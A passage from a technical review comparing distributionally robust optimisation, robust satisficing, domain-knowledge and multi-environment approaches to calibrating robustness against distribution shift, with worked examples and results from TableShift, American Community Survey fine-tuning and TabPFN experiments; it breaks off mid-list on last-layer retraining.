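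Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, say the main advantage of satisficing is that it covers every distribution at a finite distance, while DRO gives no guarantee outside its set. DRO's certificate does stop at the edge of the set, but its dual solution also gives a guarantee beyond it. For the first model, the certificate extended from radius 0.73 is the line $0.19 + 0.070t$, which is also the satisficing guarantee for a target of 0.19.

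The two methods can even produce the same model. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, prove for Wasserstein distances that every DRO radius has a matching target at which the satisficing solution is also the DRO solution. They also show that, for every distance $t$, the probability that the loss exceeds $\tau + kt$ is no higher than the probability that the true distribution is more than $t$ from the sample.

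The practical difference is therefore which number the developer has to supply. Saday and colleagues give the example of insulin dosing for people with type 1 diabetes, who often misestimate the carbohydrates in their meals. Plausible distributions of these errors are hard to specify, but clinicians already work with a safe range of blood glucose. Other settings have no such agreed target. Setting a target also doesn't remove the effect of the shift. Saday and colleagues note that even a perfectly informed satisficing decision can miss its target by the fragility times the distance.

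Yan and colleagues also propose a version that penalizes changes in group shares and changes within groups separately. This would suit a developer who has good evidence about one kind of shift and little about the other. Both penalties use KL divergence, however, so the penalty for a missing group is still infinite.

Calibration data can also turn a decision rule's fragility into a bound for individual cases. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) measures how far outcomes fall from a prediction, instead of how far apart two distributions are. It multiplies the rule's fragility by a cutoff computed from held-out cases. The product is an upper limit, at a chosen level of reliability, on how far the rule will miss its target.

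### What drives loss in the target population

These guarantees bound a given model's loss but don't show how a radius or target affects the loss of the model that training selects. Li and colleagues address this in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* by bounding excess loss, which is a model's loss on the target population minus the lowest loss any model could achieve there. All their bounds include the difference between the lowest achievable losses on source and target. Adding the target's lowest loss to both sides gives a bound on the target loss itself: the lowest achievable source loss, plus sampling error, plus the terms below. $W$ is the order-1 Wasserstein distance between source and target, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant that holds for every candidate model.

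| Method | Remaining effect of the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $LW$ | None |
| DRO | $L\max(W - r,\, 0)$ | The rise in worst-case risk, from radius 0 to $r$, of the best model for the source |
| Satisficing | $kW$ | The training loss above ERM's that the target allows |

Both bounds multiply a rate by a distance, but DRO reduces the distance while satisficing reduces the rate. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) had already proved in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* that $k$ never exceeds $L$, but the sampling error in their bound shrank very slowly when the data had many dimensions. The 2026 bounds shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, though their constants are still large. One sampling term in the satisficing bound is $48L/\sqrt{n}$ times the largest distance between any two examples. With the first model's slope of 0.04, groups 10 units apart and 10,000 training examples,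 that term alone is 0.19.

Neither robust method is sure to improve on ERM's bound. DRO can add as much as $Lr$ elsewhere in the bound, which cancels the whole reduction in the shift term. This happens in an example from Li and colleagues, where the loss is $|1 - \theta z|$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and every source example has $z = 1$. ERM and DRO at any radius below 1 both give $\theta = 1$. Satisficing with an allowance of 0.6 gives $\theta = 0.4$.

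| Value of $z$ in deployment | Loss under ERM and DRO | DRO bound, radius 0.5 | Loss under satisficing | Satisficing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Satisficing does much better after a large shift and worse when there is no shift. Changing DRO's radius doesn't change the model, and after a large shift it doesn't change the bound either.

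### Known size or known direction

To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues give both the same partial information about the shift.

Suppose the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. DRO uses that size as its radius, so its shift term disappears. For satisficing, the developer sets the target to the ERM model's worst-case risk at the same radius. The two costs of robustness are then equal up to sampling error, but satisficing still has the term $kW$, so DRO has the smaller bound.

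Now suppose the developer knows the direction and has to guess the size. DRO's radius is the distance to the guessed distribution, and the satisficing target is the ERM model's loss on it. Satisficing has the lower cost, again up to sampling error, because DRO also pays for protection in every other direction. Satisficing has the smaller shift term as well if

$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{k}{L}.$$

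If the fragility is half of $L$, for example, the guess has to be at most half the true distance. When the guess is correct or too large, DRO's bound has no shift term but the rest of it is larger, and the bounds don't show which method is better. If the known direction is also the worst one, DRO may do better.

Satisficing does no better than DRO in the two-group example, even though the direction is known and the calibration distribution shows only a quarter of the shift, which would seem to favor it. The target would be the first model's loss on the calibration distribution, 0.18, which rules out the second model. With the groups 10 units apart, the first model's fragility at that target is about 0.036, close to its Lipschitz constant of 0.04. The guess would have to be at most 11% of the true distance to meet the condition, and it is 25%. Both methods keep the first model and incur a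 loss of 0.30. The second model is better, but it would be eligible only with a target above 0.21, and the calibration labels give no reason to set one that high.

Li and colleagues tested the comparison on a two-product stocking problem. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other. They allowed only shifts in average demand. Under an unrestricted order-1 Wasserstein set, extra shift can raise the expected cost of every stocking decision at the same maximum rate, so DRO chooses the same stock as ERM.

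When the size of the shift was known and its direction was varied at random 500 times, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. DRO's gains over ERM came mainly from shifts that raised demand for the product whose shortages cost more, because DRO stocks more of it. When the direction was known and the size was guessed, the result depended on whether demand rose for that same product. If it did and the guess was far too small, both methods could beat ERM, and satisficing could beat DRO. If demand rose mainly for the other product, satisficing got worse quickly as the guessed size grew.

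A larger simulation had ten stores that could order stock in advance, move it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand rose in a known direction by an uncertain amount. When the guess of that amount was far too small, satisficing had a lower total cost than DRO. When the guess was too large and advance orders cost 5 per unit, DRO ordered far too much and did worse than both satisficing and ERM. If advance orders cost 20 per unit instead, DRO could do better than satisficing.

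These results compare ways of setting a radius and a target, not the full range of models each method can produce. In the store simulation, Li and colleagues calculated the target at which satisficing would make the same decision as DRO. When advance orders were cheap, this target was, for most sizes of shift, well above the one their rule chose. Much of DRO's disadvantage in that case came from translating the same guess into a more cautious setting.

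### Satisficing with an ensemble of language models

In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) apply satisficing to classification with eight pretrained language models. They average the models' predicted probabilities, using the weights that minimise fragility. Their adversary can change only the proportions of the classes, and KL divergence measures the change. The divergence is finite even for a population made up of a single class, as long as that class appears in the reference data.

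The experiments used movie reviews with five levels of sentiment (SST-5) and questions of six types (TREC), gradually shifting the test set toward the hardest class. They also used online comments from several demographic groups (CivilComments) and news headlines from later years than the training data (HuffPost). The table gives accuracy on the hardest class, the worst group or the worst year.

| Test | ERM | DRO | Earlier KL satisficing method | New ensemble |
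|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, hardest class only | 28.3% | 32.5% | 28.8% | 36.3% |
| TREC, hardest class only | 67.1% | 69.9% | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.8% | 57.7% | 56.3% | 59.7% |
| HuffPost, worst year | 76.8% | 75.6% | 76.7% | 77.2% |

Satisficing alone doesn't explain the gains, because Yan and colleagues' earlier satisficing method did no better than DRO on three of the four tests. The new ensemble also uses a different loss and an adversary that can change only class proportions. The DRO baseline was Group DRO, which has no radius to calibrate, so the results don't show how the ensemble compares with a well-tuned radius. On a test set with only one class, any method that predicts that class more often scores higher, although the ensemble also had the highest average accuracy across all levels of shift on SST-5 and TREC.

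The choice of target mattered as much as the choice of a radius would. On SST-5, Cetinkaya and colleagues varied the target from 0.65 to 0.94, measured as the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The ensemble beat DRO on the hardest class only at targets above about 0.75, and it did best near 0.9. However, higher targets lowered the ensemble's accuracy when the class proportions hadn't changed.

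## Whether calibration data can bound a later shift

A bound that depends on the distance to deployment is useful only if someone can estimate that distance. The argument for estimating it from calibration labels has two premises:

- Measurement: the labels reveal how far the calibration distribution lies from the source.
- Persistence: the deployment distribution will lie no further from the source than the calibration distribution does.

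If both are true, a radius fitted to the calibration labels covers deployment.

Forty labels give a poor estimate of a shift, but more labels or an assumption about groups can fix that, so suppose the developer knows the calibration distribution exactly. Persistence assumes only that the later shift is no larger than the present one, and allows it to go in a completely different direction. The causes of the present shift, such as an ageing population, also often continue.

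However, if the cause of a shift continues, the population can keep shifting. If group B's share rises by ten points a year, it reaches 20% after one year and 50% after four. The chi-squared radius needed for coverage grows from 0.11 to 1.78 over that time, even though the process hasn't changed. If yearly changes are instead independent and average zero, they partly cancel, but the typical change in share after four years is still twice the change after one.

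### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose group B makes up 10% of the source distribution and 20% of the calibration distribution. In deployment, its share could stay at 20% or grow to 50%. The source and calibration data have the same distribution in both cases, so any rule that computes a radius from those data is equally likely to give a particular radius in either case.

The radius here is measured by group B's share. To cover deployment in the growing world with 95% probability, a rule must give a radius of at least 0.40 at least 95% of the time. It then gives a radius that large just as often in the steady world, where 0.10 would have been enough. A rule that usually gives a radius below 0.40 in the steady world therefore usually fails in the growing one. This is true for any algorithm and any number of calibration labels.

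Changing the shape of the set doesn't help. If a rule covers each world's deployment distribution with 95% probability, its set must contain both distributions at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a certificate computed without a set. The first model's loss is 0.30 in the growing world, so a certificate that is reliable in both worlds must usually be at least 0.30 in the steady world, where the loss is 0.18. If the developer can't rule out any later distribution, the only safe certificate is the largest possible loss.

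The choice of model has a similar limit. The first model has a loss 0.04 lower in the steady world, and the second has a loss 0.05 lower in the growing one. Choosing the first model with probability 4/9 gives an expected excess loss of about 0.022 in both worlds. Any other probability gives a larger expected excess loss in one of them.

### When unlabelled deployment data are not enough

If the features reveal each person's group, counting the groups in unlabelled data from deployment would distinguish the steady world from the growing one. But *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that unlabelled target data are not enough in general.

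They study a learner that has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and consider three assumptions:

- The populations differ only by a covariate shift.
- The two feature distributions are similar, judged by the regions on which the available classifiers can disagree.
- Some available classifier has a low error on both populations.

One of their examples uses classifiers that split a line at a threshold. The source points lie at $\xi, 3\xi, 5\xi, \dots$ and all have the label 0, while the target points lie at $0, 2\xi, 4\xi, \dots$ and all have the label 1. No point has two labels, so the covariate shift assumption holds. Threshold classifiers can barely separate the two sets of points, yet the best one for the source is wrong on nearly every target point.

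In a second world, the target points all have the label 0. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, and any classifier's error rates in the two worlds sum to 1. So for every algorithm there is a world in which its error is at least ½ with probability at least ½. Covariate shift and similar features are therefore not enough to guarantee learning. A related construction shows that covariate shift and a good joint classifier are not enough either. Similar features and a good joint classifier are enough, even without covariate shift.

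Adapting to unlabelled data can even make a model much worse. In another pair of examples, the source data are the same in both, and the target features all come from one small region. Reweighting the source to match those features brings the target error close to 0 in the first example and close to 1 in the second, while ordinary training on the source gives an error close to 1 in the first and close to 0 in the second.

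These theorems assume no target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues leave the case with some labels to future work. Calibration labels solve the problem for the calibration distribution, but the deployment distribution is then the unlabelled target. If its feature values appear in neither the source nor the calibration data, the same two worlds are again consistent with the data.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible feature values increases. They also identify settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which are often much cheaper than labelled data.

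These results concern the worst case. Every algorithm fails on some populations, but those populations may be rare, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that domain adaptation works in practice. A guarantee still needs an assumption strong enough to exclude those populations. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, similarly call learning under an arbitrary unknown shift "hopeless" in general, and instead assume that the developer knows something about the shifted distribution.

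### Using domain knowledge

Domain knowledge can separate worlds that the data cannot. The retailer, for instance, knew about its promotion whatever its labels showed.

Sutter and colleagues express such knowledge as limits on averages. For example, a hospital whose training data contain too many older men may know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. Many distributions satisfy these limits, and the method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the source. It then puts a KL ball around an estimate of that distribution to allow for sampling error. With $N$ training examples and a radius of $r$, the probability that the model's loss exceeds its certificate falls roughly as $e^{-rN}$.

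They defend this choice with a theorem about large samples. If a large sample from the source satisfied the limit by chance, it would look like the distribution their method picks. But real shifts needn't happen by chance, and the guarantee covers only the chosen distribution. Suppose the developer in the two-group example knows that group B's share will be between 20% and 50%. The method picks 20%, because that is closest to the source. If the share is actually 50%, the ball contains the deployment distribution only if its radius is at least 0.19, however many source examples there are. A more cautious developer could take the worst case over the whole interval, which gives the first model a valid certificate of 0.30.

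Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, use domain knowledge to set both the radius of a Wasserstein set and the cost of changing each feature. For each numerical feature, an expert or historical data supply a range $\pm u$ and the probability $\rho$ that the feature's change will stay within it. The researchers assume that changes follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and has exponential tails. The cost of changing the feature by one unit is then

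$$\gamma = \frac{-\log(1-\rho)}{u},$$

and the radius is $-\log\theta$, where a smaller $\theta$ gives more robustness.

Suppose an expert is 90% sure that recorded ages will change by at most one year and that reported monthly incomes will change by at most $500. A one-year change in age then counts as much toward the radius as a $500 change in income, about 2.3 each. At $\theta = 0.1$ the radius is also 2.3, so the adversary can change everyone's age by a year or everyone's income by $500, but not both. This gives the developer a principled way to compare features measured in different units.

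Compared with the best existing method, the calibrated model raised average AUROC by up to 18% and worst-case AUROC by up to 48%. It also performed well when the estimates behind the calibration were imprecise. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for decision trees. Robust trees improved worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% when the researchers knew the shift, and by similar amounts when they knew the calibration parameters only imperfectly.

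None of this guarantees coverage. The developer still has to choose $\theta$, and under the Laplace assumption the average change in each numerical feature has a cost of 1. With ten such features, the cost of moving everyone to their new values would be about 10, more than four times the radius in the example. An expert who wrongly believes a feature is stable also assigns a high cost to changing it, which can leave a large change in that feature outside the set. If the ranges come from historical data, the method again depends on persistence.

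### How many past environments a guarantee needs

Data from several past environments, such as different hospitals or cities, can support persistence more directly. Let $D_1, \dots, D_K$ be the distances from the source to $K$ past environments, and $D_{K+1}$ the distance to the next one. Suppose these distances are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if we reorder them. Each is then equally likely to be larger than all the others, and at most one of them can be. So

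$$\Pr\!\left(D_{K+1} > \max_{i \le K} D_i\right) \le \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

If the developer sets the radius to the largest past shift, the set misses the next environment with probability at most 5% with 19 past environments and at most 1% with 99. With one past environment, as in the original proposal, the limit is 50%. Doubling the radius doesn't improve this guarantee, because the probability that the second shift is more than twice the first can still be close to 50%.

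This argument works for any distance, any kind of shift and any number of features. It can also tolerate an unusual environment, because the second-largest of 39 past shifts gives the same 5% as the largest of 19.

However, the 5% is an average over the possible past environments, and the 19 that the developer saw may all have been mild. If environments are independent, there is about a 14% chance that the next shift has more than a 10% probability of exceeding the largest shift among the 19. The developer would need 59 environments to be 95% sure that this probability is below 5%.

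The bound also assumes that the developer measures every past shift without error. If the developer instead uses a 99.7% reliable upper limit for each distance, the largest of 19 such limits can fail up to about 11% of the time.

Exchangeability is harder to secure. If group B's share rises every year, each new year brings the largest shift so far, so a radius based on the past 19 years is always too small. Pilot hospitals and later buyers may not be exchangeable either.

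Collecting more labels from one environment doesn't replace collecting data from more environments. Suppose group B's share averages 20% across environments with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the developer wants to estimate that average.

| Environments | Labels from each | Total labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 11.7 points |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10.0 points |
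| 20 | 2 | 40 | 6.5 points |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 2.3 points |

All the labels from one environment are affected by whatever makes that environment unusual. Collecting more of them gives a more precise estimate of its group share but no information about how much other environments vary. Splitting one large sample into 19 random parts doesn't help, because all 19 parts measure the same shift. The developer still needs enough labels from each environment, because two labels are too few to estimate how far it has shifted.

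### Sizing a radius from other cities

*Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) sets a KL radius using data from an experiment on 180,002 voters in 101 Michigan cities. Some voters received one of four letters encouraging them to vote in the August 2006 primary, and the others received nothing. Blanchet, Si and colleagues wanted a rule for choosing what to send each voter in a new city, where voters' characteristics and their responses to the letters might both differ.

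They held out 20% of the training cities and estimated the KL divergence between the voters in those cities and the voters in the rest. Each estimate was the sum of two parts, one for the voters' features and one for how outcomes depended on those features. They grouped the values of some features, such as year of birth, to avoid infinite estimates. Across 100 random splits, about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

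They then tested decision trees on each of the 101 cities after training on the other 100. The score was the turnout rate minus the cost of the letters. In the worst 5% of cities, the ordinary tree scored −0.110 or lower. This cutoff rose to −0.079 with a radius of 0.2 and −0.068 with a radius of 0.3, but did not improve further at 0.4. An example tree trained at 0.4 assigned no letter to most voters.

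The robust trees therefore did better in bad cities, but a radius of 0.2 doesn't provide 90% coverage of new cities. The 100 splits reuse the same cities, so they aren't 100 independent environments. Each held-out group pools about 20 cities, whose differences partly cancel. Because KL divergence is convex, the distance from the pooled group to the remaining cities is at most the voter-weighted average of the individual cities' distances. A single new city can easily be further away. All the data come from one election in one state, so they provide no evidence about the next election.

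Blanchet and colleagues think this approach works well if the new environment differs from the old ones in similar ways, but they call the choice of radius "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure". As an alternative, they suggest setting a budget for robustness, like an insurance premium, and choosing the largest radius whose worst-case value stays within that budget. In the two-group example, a developer willing to raise the certificate from 0.14 to 0.19 could cover group B shares up to 22.5%. Developers can use this method without forecasting the shift, but it provides no evidence that the radius is large enough.

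### Many small random shifts

One environment can reveal more if its shift is the sum of many small random changes. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, model data collection in this way. They divide the possible examples into many equally likely cells and multiply each cell's probability by an independent random weight. The average of any quantity $\psi$ over $n$ examples then has a variance of about

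$$\frac{\delta^2}{n}\operatorname{Var}(\psi),$$

where $\delta = 1$ means that there is no shift. Because $\delta$ is the same for every quantity, it can be estimated from a single dataset by comparing several reasonable estimates of the same thing. If they disagree more than sampling error would explain, the excess reveals the strength of the shift.

Random shifts do much less harm than worst-case shifts of the same size. Suppose there are 100 cells and the random weights have a standard deviation equal to their mean, which puts the chi-squared distance from the source at about 1. An adversary with a chi-squared radius of 1 could raise the first model's loss from 0.14 to 0.26. A random shift of that size typically changes the average of a quantity by a tenth of its standard deviation, which is 0.012 for this model's loss.

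The model avoids the 50% limit for a single environment because every measured quantity provides more evidence about the strength of the shift. But this evidence covers only the calibration shift, and the developer still has to assume that the deployment shift will be no stronger. Suppose the ten-point rise in group B's share is typical of the random changes. The 40-point rise in deployment is then four times the typical size, and under the model a rise that large has a probability of about 1 in 30,000. In the growing world, that probability would be far too low.

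The guarantee is also weaker than coverage in one particular deployment, since *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) describes confidence intervals based on this model as valid on average over both sampling error and random shifts. The formal results in *Calibrated inference* apply only to shifts about as small as the sampling error, although Jeong and Rothenhäusler expect the method to be useful for larger ones.

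*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) extends the model to several related datasets and checks its fit. On gene-expression data from 44 human tissues, differences between tissues in the averages of 1,000 gene-pair measurements closely followed the normal distribution that the model predicts. The paper also uses data from California and Puerto Rico to predict incomes in other American states, weighting the two sources by how well their mix of about 500 occupations matched the target state's. For Texas and Washington, this weighting kept the error low as more data from Puerto Rico was added, while equal weighting and ordinary importance weighting eventually did worse.

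The strongest argument for this model is that many real differences come from numerous small causes, and there is no reason to expect them to combine to hurt a particular classifier. The model is weak when the shift comes from a single large change, such as the retailer's promotion. Jeong and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that real shifts may combine both kinds and leave that case to future work.

### Predicting the unseen part of a shift

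Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested whether the visible part of a shift predicts the hidden part. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, covering 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one site from its participants' features and the full data from the other.

Prediction intervals that adjusted only for differences in features (covariate shift) missed the target site's result too often. On a standardised scale, however, the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift, so the researchers used the covariate shift as a limit on the conditional shift. Intervals based on this limit were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals, which were also reliable when the researchers used data to set the size of the worst case.

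This suggests that a developer could use unlabelled deployment data to measure the covariate shift, and use that measurement to bound the conditional shift, instead of assuming that a later shift will be no larger than an earlier one. This can't support a certificate issued before the deployment data arrive.

The evidence also compares sites that were trying to run the same experiment, rather than earlier and later populations. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to similar settings, where differences arise naturally despite efforts to avoid them. They warn that the pattern may not hold when recruitment changes, for example if one study uses university students and the next only middle-aged people.

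## Tuning the radius or retraining the model

Even if the deployment distribution resembles the calibration distribution, tuning a radius may be a poor use of the calibration labels, because a developer could also train the model on them. A developer with 64 labels could use them to choose a radius, fine-tune the model (continue its training on the new examples), refit only its last layer, or do some mixture of these.

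### One number or many

Tuning the radius can only select among the models that DRO produces from source data at different radii. If none of them suits the target, better tuning doesn't help.

In this example, a single feature $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label equals $\beta x$ plus normal noise of variance 1. In the source, $\beta = 1$. A model that predicts $wx$ has an expected squared loss of $1 + (w - \beta)^2$, so its excess loss over the best model is $(w-\beta)^2$.

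With plentiful source data, ERM gives $w = 1$, and so does chi-squared DRO at every radius. The model's errors on the source are normally distributed for every $w$, so at a given radius its worst-case risk is the same multiple of its average loss whatever $w$ is. Wasserstein DRO with squared distances and fixed labels adds $r|w|$ to the square root of the average loss, where $r$ is the radius. As $r$ grows from 0 to about 0.71, $w$ shrinks from 1 to 0, and it stays at 0 for larger radii.

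The developer could also ignore the source and fit the slope to 32 calibration labels, which gives an average excess loss of 1/30.

| Slope in the calibration distribution | ERM, or chi-squared DRO at any radius | Wasserstein DRO at its best radius | Slope refitted on 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The results in the third column are optimistic, because 32 labels are only enough to estimate the best radius roughly. Even with that advantage, DRO can't match refitting when the relationship reverses, as the one between large discounts and customers leaving seems to have done at the retailer.

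The excess loss from refitting grows with the number of features. With $d$ independent features and $m$ labels, it averages $d/(m-d-1)$, which is about 1.8 for 20 features and 32 labels. Practical methods therefore start from the source model and either change it only slightly or change only a few of its parameters.

### Two benchmarks from 2023

Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang, Peng Cui and Hongseok Namkoong compared 169 pairs of source and target populations in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with that study, cites it as evidence that DRO is ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. Zeng and colleagues think conditional shift is common in such data because tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. With images, by contrast,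 people usually agree on the right label wherever the picture was taken.

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission. No method consistently beat standard boosted-tree models. The robust methods tended to narrow the gap between source and target accuracy by lowering source accuracy without raising target accuracy.

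DRO over individual examples gave mixed results. For public health insurance, it raised a plain neural network's target accuracy from 61.2% to 64.7%, though the best tree model reached 69.0%. For hypertension, it lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 41.6%. A model that predicted nobody had hypertension would also score 41.6%, because 58.4% of the target population had it.

Group DRO did better on average, but Gardner and colleagues had applied it only to a plain network. When they combined it with three stronger neural networks on five tasks, they found little or no evidence that it reduced the gap. They suggest that Group DRO may mainly help weak models.

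These tests used no target data, and the researchers chose every method's settings by accuracy on the source. The results are evidence against uncalibrated DRO, but they don't show whether the researchers would have found a better radius with a few target labels.

The TableShift results show no clear link between conditional shift and lost accuracy, which also seems to conflict with what Liu and colleagues found. But the TableShift measure of conditional shift compares a network's internal activations on the two populations without using the target labels, so it can't detect a change in labels among people with the same features. Lost accuracy did correlate with changes in the overall mix of labels, which conditional shift can cause.

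In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) later attributed ERM's strong results to hidden variables that affect both features and outcome, and whose distribution differs between environments. In one simulation, the outcome rose with the feature inside every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downward. Group DRO made a similar mistake. Giving the model summary statistics of the feature in each environment, such as its mean, recovered the right direction. Adding a second feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions further. A developer in this position might gain more from recording another feature than from labelling more people.

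### Fine-tuning on 32 labels

Zeng and colleagues used the American Community Survey, a large household survey, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a young adult has moved in the past year, and whether someone on a low income has public health insurance. Each of the three tasks had 2,550 pairs of source and target states. For each pair, they trained on 20,000 people from the source state and tested on 20,000 from the target. Across all pairs, they compared 22 algorithms in 261,000 configurations. Five of the algorithms were forms of DRO, based on KL, chi-squared, CVaR, Wasserstein distance, and a combination of Wasserstein distance and KL.

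They chose each method's settings by its macro F1 score on 32 labels from the target state. For any DRO method whose settings include the radius, this means choosing the radius on held-out data. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives both classes equal weight.

Their method turns each person's record into sentences, uses a language model to convert the sentences into 4,096 numbers (an embedding), and trains a small neural network on those numbers. They can then fine-tune the network on another 32 target labels. The table shows how often the network beat every method that used the original features, counting only pairs of states where the best method led the second best by more than one point.

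| Task | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

Fine-tuning helped most where the conditional shift was largest. It raised the score by an average of 5.4 points on the 500 public insurance pairs with the largest conditional shifts, compared with 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs. Without fine-tuning, the embeddings had made the network worse on these 500 pairs, but with it the network beat XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree model, by 2.2 points.

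Other differences between the models confound this comparison of fine-tuning with DRO. The fine-tuned network had 64 target labels, while the DRO models had 32. The DRO models also used the original features, so the results don't show how well DRO would have done with the embeddings. Four of the five DRO models were support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier.

### Dividing 64 labels

Zeng and colleagues also compared using all 64 target labels for validation with using 32 for validation and 32 for fine-tuning. On the 500 hardest pairs for each task, splitting the labels worked clearly better for moving house and public insurance, but only marginally better for income.

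Doubling a validation set does fairly little to reduce selection error. With ten candidate models and losses between 0 and 1, going from 32 to 64 labels lowers the earlier bound on the error in each model's observed loss only from 0.31 to 0.22. The second 32 labels were more useful as training data, at least on two tasks. But the test used validation to choose settings such as the learning rate and network width, not to tune a radius, so it is only indirect evidence about the proposal.

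How the model learns from the labels also matters. Fine-tuning the whole network and fine-tuning a small set of added parameters gave similar results. The researchers also tried writing the 32 labelled examples out as text and giving their embedding to the network as background information. On the income task, this did about as well as fine-tuning. It did worse on the other two tasks, and on the moving-house task it did worse than using no target examples.

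To explain why so few labels can help, Zeng and colleagues use a bound from earlier work on domain adaptation. Suppose a share $\beta$ of all the labels come from the target, and training gives the target error a weight of $\alpha$. The part of the bound due to the shift is proportional to $1-\alpha$, while the part due to sampling error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}.$$

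With 32 target labels and 20,000 source labels, this factor is 1 if every example counts equally and about 12.5 if the target examples together get half the weight, so halving the effect of the shift multiplies the sampling error by more than 12. The researchers conjecture that embeddings help by making the relation between features and labels more similar across states, so a light adjustment is enough. They offer this only as a rough guide, because such bounds are uninformative for neural networks.

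### When the best radius is zero

An October 2026 study by Kim and colleagues uses no target labels, but it tests whether a radius is worth tuning. TabPFN predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled examples and adding up the attention it gives to each label. In the simulation with two majority and two minority groups, TabPFN gave only 23% of its attention to examples from the new case's own group for a typical minority case, compared with 97% for a typical majority case.

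The researchers trained a small part of the model that rescales these comparisons, which holds 8,320 of the model's 53 million parameters. To replace missing group records, they sorted the training examples with each label into two clusters and applied Group DRO to the four resulting groups. Attention to a minority case's own group rose to 56%.

They tested the method on five datasets, on subjects such as bank marketing and taxi journeys, and on three transfers between American states for income prediction. The table gives accuracy averaged over datasets or transfers. The standard fine-tuning in the fifth row used only source data.

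| Method | Five datasets, mean over groups | Five datasets, worst group | State transfers, mean over groups | State transfers, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 69.1% | 45.6% | 73.6% | 60.9% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 70.0% | 47.8% | 73.4% | 60.9% |
| KL DRO | 69.0% | 43.2% | 74.8% | 61.2% |
| TabPFN | 73.8% | 47.9% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN, standard fine-tuning | 73.9% | 48.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |
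| TabPFN, Group DRO on clusters | 79.3% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 68.3% |

The first three rows come from an earlier paper by other researchers and don't use a pretrained model, so part of the difference may come from TabPFN. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained the same small part of TabPFN with a chi-squared set over individual examples. Their definition of chi-squared includes a factor of ½, which the radii below leave out.

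| Chi-squared radius | Worst group, five datasets | Worst group, income within and between states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 65.3% |
| 0.89 | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| 4.5 | 37.8% | 59.4% |
| 32 | 37.2% | 59.6% |
| 162 | 37.1% | 60.1% |

A radius of zero gave the best worst-group accuracy in both columns. If that is the best radius, even perfect calibration would only give the developer the model they would have had without DRO. But the smallest positive radius tested was 0.89, about eight times the 0.11 that covers the calibration distribution in the two-group example, so a smaller positive radius might have helped.

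Kim and colleagues also tried a version with a Wasserstein radius for changes in the features. On the one dataset where they varied that radius, from 0 to 1, worst-group validation accuracy stayed at about 70.4%, so using target labels to tune it would have made almost no difference.

The choice of groups mattered much more. Using eight clusters per label instead of two lowered worst-group accuracy on the five datasets from 72.6% to 61.4%. For the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan, the method with two clusters per label lowered TabPFN's worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4%, while training with the true groups raised it to 76.4%, about ten points higher than with the clusters.

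### Retraining only the last layer

Group records also make a simpler method possible. Most neural networks compute a list of internal features $\phi(x)$ and then combine them in a final linear layer. Last-layer retraining works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on source data with ERM.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Collect a small sample with equal numbers from each group.
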